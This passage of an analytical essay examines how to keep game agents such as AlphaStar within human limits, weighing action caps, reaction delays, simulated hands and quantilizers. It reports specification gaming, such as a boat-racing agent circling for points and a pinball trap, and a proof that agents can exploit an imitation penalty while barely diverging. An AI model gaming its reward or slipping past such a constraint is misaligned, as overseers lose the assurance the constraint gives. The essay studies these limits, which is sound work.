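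Suppose an agent in a StarCraft fight may take 25 actions in five seconds, must wait 250 milliseconds before responding to anything, and misses 4 per cent of its clicks. People can match each of these figures individually, but not all of them in the same task.

| | Actions per second | Time to respond | Accuracy on small targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person giving easy orders in a fight | 5 | Mostly planned in advance | Few to aim at |
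| Person waiting for one expected attack | 1 | 250 ms | Pointer already in place |
| Person picking hurt soldiers out of a crowd | About 1 | More than 1 second | 96% |
| Agent | 5 | 250 ms | 96% |

Now suppose that another of the agent's soldiers gets hurt every 200 milliseconds, about 400 pixels from the last one. The agent clicks 250 milliseconds after each injury and hits 24 out of 25 soldiers, so it stays within all three limits. This takes the agent five seconds. A person needs about 0.8 seconds to reach each soldier, by the earlier estimate from Fitts's law, or 20 seconds for all 25. A professional who moved twice as fast would still need 10 seconds.

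The AI researcher Mike Cook, cited by Canaan and colleagues, had a similar impression of OpenAI Five. Its reaction time was roughly human, but it coordinated powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

Limits tight enough to exclude every superhuman sequence would also exclude much of what people do. A designer using an action cap alone would have to allow only about six actions in five seconds to rule out the example above, but a person can give 50 orders in that time by holding down a key.

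The third premise is the least certain, though trained agents do often exploit loopholes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a boat-racing agent that maximised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. The agent learned to do this because training reinforced whatever raised the score. AlphaStar's combat bursts in December 2018 fit the same pattern.

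Superhuman actions don't always help an agent. When Fuchs and colleagues capped how fast their driving agent could turn the wheel, its lap times hardly changed. Even when such actions would help, training can fail to find a useful sequence of them or take too long to do so. So although a cap can't guarantee human-like play, a capped agent won't necessarily be superhuman.

### Would more limits close the gap?

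One option is to add more limits. A player in the TL.net discussion *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) asked whether AlphaStar could be made to select units by dragging boxes. The player also estimated that even the best humans miss about a quarter of the transports that appear on the overview map and two thirds of the cloaked units that cross the screen. They asked whether AlphaStar missed such units too.

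Each of these changes would make the agent more human, but using fixed percentages would repeat the original mistake. Suppose a professional misses 5 per cent of transports in quiet periods and 45 per cent during battles, when the professional is busy. If half the transports arrive in each, the professional misses 25 per cent overall. An agent that missed a random 25 per cent would match this average, but it would miss far too many in quiet periods and far too few during battles. A transport sent during a battle would get past the agent 25 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the professional.

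A designer could set a different rate for battles, but people's attention also depends on the battle's size, its location and what they expect. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that human-like interaction needs at least two or three parameters for speed alone. Another pointed out that nobody can measure a player's physical speed in a fight on its own, because every click also involves recognising something and making a decision.

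The former StarCraft coach in the same discussion thought the complaints would never end. If DeepMind fixed the action rate, critics could object to the agent's precision, and if it added a virtual mouse, they could object that human eyes can't take in the whole screen at once. The coach saw this as a reason to stop worrying about fairness. But the list of complaints is useful to anyone who wants assurance that an agent stays within human limits, because every complaint is about what human hands, eyes or attention can do. A designer could simulate those directly instead of adding restrictions one at a time.

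One commenter suggested giving the simulated mouse momentum, so that the agent would have to move it by applying forces. If the simulated hand also became less accurate at higher speeds, separate caps on speed and precision would be unnecessary. This is the best version of the proposal to add more limits, though it would also need a simulated eye.

Keeping an agent within human physical limits mainly makes it harder to train. According to DeepMind's Choi, a good interface for research has to be human-like, capture the complexity of the game and suit deep learning, the method used to train neural networks like AlphaStar's. A simulated hand makes the interface more human-like but less suited to deep learning, because a single order becomes a long series of small movements. Another LessWrong commenter expected that an agent with such an interface would eventually play much as AlphaStar already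 did, but would need more computing power to train. Nobody appears to have tested this in the full game.

### Would a cap below human level be enough?

An agent capped far below the action rate of any professional can still work faster than a person, because it can do more with each action. Suppose an agent may take 60 actions a minute and uses each one to pull three hurt soldiers out of a crowd of thirty. By the earlier estimate, the same rescue takes a person about 1.84 seconds, so the agent would do in one minute what takes a person 110 seconds. To make the agent slower than a person at this task, the cap would have to be about 32 actions a minute, or lower if the agent could rescue twelve soldiers at once.

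Another commenter proposed a single strict limit on reactions, a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. This would make the effect of every command uncertain, push the agent to plan further ahead, and avoid the work of calibrating many limits. The commenter asked what use a high action rate and perfect accuracy would be after such a delay. Speed and accuracy would be less useful in a sudden skirmish, but they would still help whenever the agent could predict half a second ahead. For example, it could send precise orders to three groups on different parts of the map if it had planned them in time.

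Strict limits are still a good way to test an agent's decisions, and AlphaStar agents remained fairly strong when DeepMind cut their action cap by three quarters. A sceptic could still attribute a win to precision, but checking the replays for fights that depended on it would usually show whether that was true. A strict cap makes superhuman play rarer and less useful, but doesn't guarantee that it never happens.

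### Staying close to what people do

Designers can require an agent to stay close to recorded human behaviour instead of restricting its actions. AlphaStar's training loosely enforced this by penalising departures from human play, while a *quantilizer* provides a mathematical guarantee.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Quantilizers were meant to stop powerful AI systems from taking extreme actions when their goals leave out something people care about. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a set of actions weighted, for example, by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by the expected value of their results, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original weights.

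If D(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The actions the agent keeps have a total human probability of q, so their probabilities must be multiplied by 1/q to add up to 1. All other actions drop to zero, except that an action on the boundary may be kept in part. No action or group of actions therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be with a person, and the same limit applies to any event that depends on this one choice.

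The table shows a made-up decision before a battle. The chances of winning are the agent's own estimates.

| Plan | How often professionals choose it | Estimated chance of winning | How often a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on three fronts with precise rescues | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| Attack from two sides | 9.9% | 60% | 99% |
| Hold the position | 50% | 50% | 0% |
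| Retreat | 40% | 40% | 0% |

An ordinary agent trained to win would always choose the first plan. The quantilizer chooses it 1 per cent of the time, which is ten times as often as professionals do. It wins about 60 per cent of its games, compared with the 47 per cent it would win if it chose plans as professionals do. It would never choose the first plan if professionals never did.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely to be safe even if nobody has checked every one. A limit on action rate or reaction time has no comparable guarantee, because it permits every plan that fits within it.

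The drawback is that the quantilizer gives up the difference between 60 and 90 per cent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects such approaches to be a poor tradeoff as a safety measure, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not only the dangerous part. This may be acceptable for a game-playing agent, since the limit is meant to prevent wins that depend on superhuman play.

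### From one choice to a whole game

A StarCraft game involves thousands of choices, and the guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each one separately. After n choices, a particular sequence can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it would be with a person. Suppose the agent always picks from the better half of what people do. If the quality of each human choice were independent of the others, a person would make 22 such choices in a row about once in 4.2 million attempts, while the agent would do so every time.

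| Number of choices | Most that a sequence's probability can grow, with q = 0.5 for each choice | q needed for each choice to keep the growth to 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.1 |
| 22 | 4.2 million times | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | About 10⁶⁰² times | 0.9988 |

To keep the tenfold bound over 2,000 choices, the agent could discard only the worst 0.12 per cent of human actions at each choice, so it would do little more than imitate a person. MIRI notes that Taylor's paper had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

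Carey avoids this problem by treating a complete way of playing as a single action. The quantilizer then ranks whole recorded games by score and imitates the best fraction. Carey tested this on two simple physics simulations and a pinball video game, using 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts per task. In the pinball game, a player can keep scoring indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey penalised this trick but left the penalty out of the agent's reward.

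In all three tasks, agents trained only to maximise their given reward exploited it and did badly by Carey's real measure. The quantilizers did better than these agents, but they clearly outperformed plain imitation of all the recordings in only one simulation, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other simulation and the pinball game. Carey's quantilizers were also only approximate, because they had a limited sample of human play and copied it imperfectly.

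StarCraft would add another difficulty because almost every game between two people has one winner and one loser. Ranking recordings by result alone would therefore separate only the better half from the worse. To pick out the best tenth, a designer would need some other measure of how well each person played.

### When the imitation is wrong

Even a bound on whole games only keeps the agent close to a model of human play, and the model can be wrong about how people play. Suppose no human ever selects twelve scattered soldiers in a tenth of a second, but a network trained on replays gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then do it once in 100 opportunities and still satisfy its bound.

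Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this problem can become severe for the kind of penalty AlphaStar used, which measures divergence from an imitation of people. In a new situation, a good imitator must be uncertain about what people would do, so it gives some probability to many actions they would never take. A reward-maximizing agent can then exploit those actions while incurring only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while diverging very little from the imitator.

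More training data helps only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible. A StarCraft agent might cause one by building a combination of units that appears in no replay. The proof concerns an idealised imitator, but Cohen and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem when they trained a language model with this kind of penalty.

Small divergences also add up. If an agent diverges from human play by 0.02 per action, each choice looks almost human. Over 2,000 actions the total is 40, and an observer with a perfect model of both players would typically put the odds that the agent was playing at more than 10¹⁷ to one.

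Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet has a practical way to build the ideal version. A game-playing agent can't pause a live match to ask for help. It could instead do nothing until the situation became familiar again, which would be safe but would sometimes lose the game.

### What replays leave out

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. StarCraft has an obvious source in its huge supply of human replays, but these record commands and not the hand movements behind them. If a player selects three soldiers and sends them to safety, the replay records those commands but not how the pointer got there, how hard the player had to concentrate or whether the player meant to select a fourth.

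The timing of commands in human replays contains some indirect information about how fast people's hands can move. No human replay will show 25 difficult rescues in five seconds, so a perfect model of whole games would give that sequence a probability of zero. But a network that learns to predict the next command is trained on many replays in which a player rescues one soldier, and many in which a player acts quickly. It can easily combine the two into a series of rescues too fast for a person, especially in a situation that the replays don't cover.

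Staying close to human play also does little to preserve human mistakes. Suppose people misclick 4 per cent of the time and the network has learned to do the same. A quantilizer with q = 0.96 can remove every misclick by discarding the worst 4 per cent of its actions. A person has about a 13 per cent chance of making 50 clicks in a row without a mistake, while this agent does it every time, even though no action has become more than about 1.04 times as likely. AlphaStar's penalty would be almost as permissive, because cutting misclicks from 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent produces a divergence of only about 0.11.

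Researchers who train driving agents have a similar gap in their data. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) describes agents that learn to stay close to recorded human driving. The recordings contain the positions and speeds of vehicles, so the researchers used a simple model of vehicle motion to infer each driver's steering and acceleration. This is reasonable because a car's path largely determines how the driver must have steered. Hand movements are much harder to infer from a list of StarCraft commands, since a player can select the same soldiers with separate clicks, a box or a saved group.

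DeepMind could have recorded professionals' mouse movements, key presses and gaze, and trained an agent to reproduce them. This would teach the agent how people trade speed for accuracy. But if the agent itself produced the errors, further training could remove them, just as it can remove misclicks learned from replays. To prevent this, the simulated hand would have to add the errors after the agent had decided where to click. The agent could then learn to avoid plans that need perfect aim, but training could not remove the errors.
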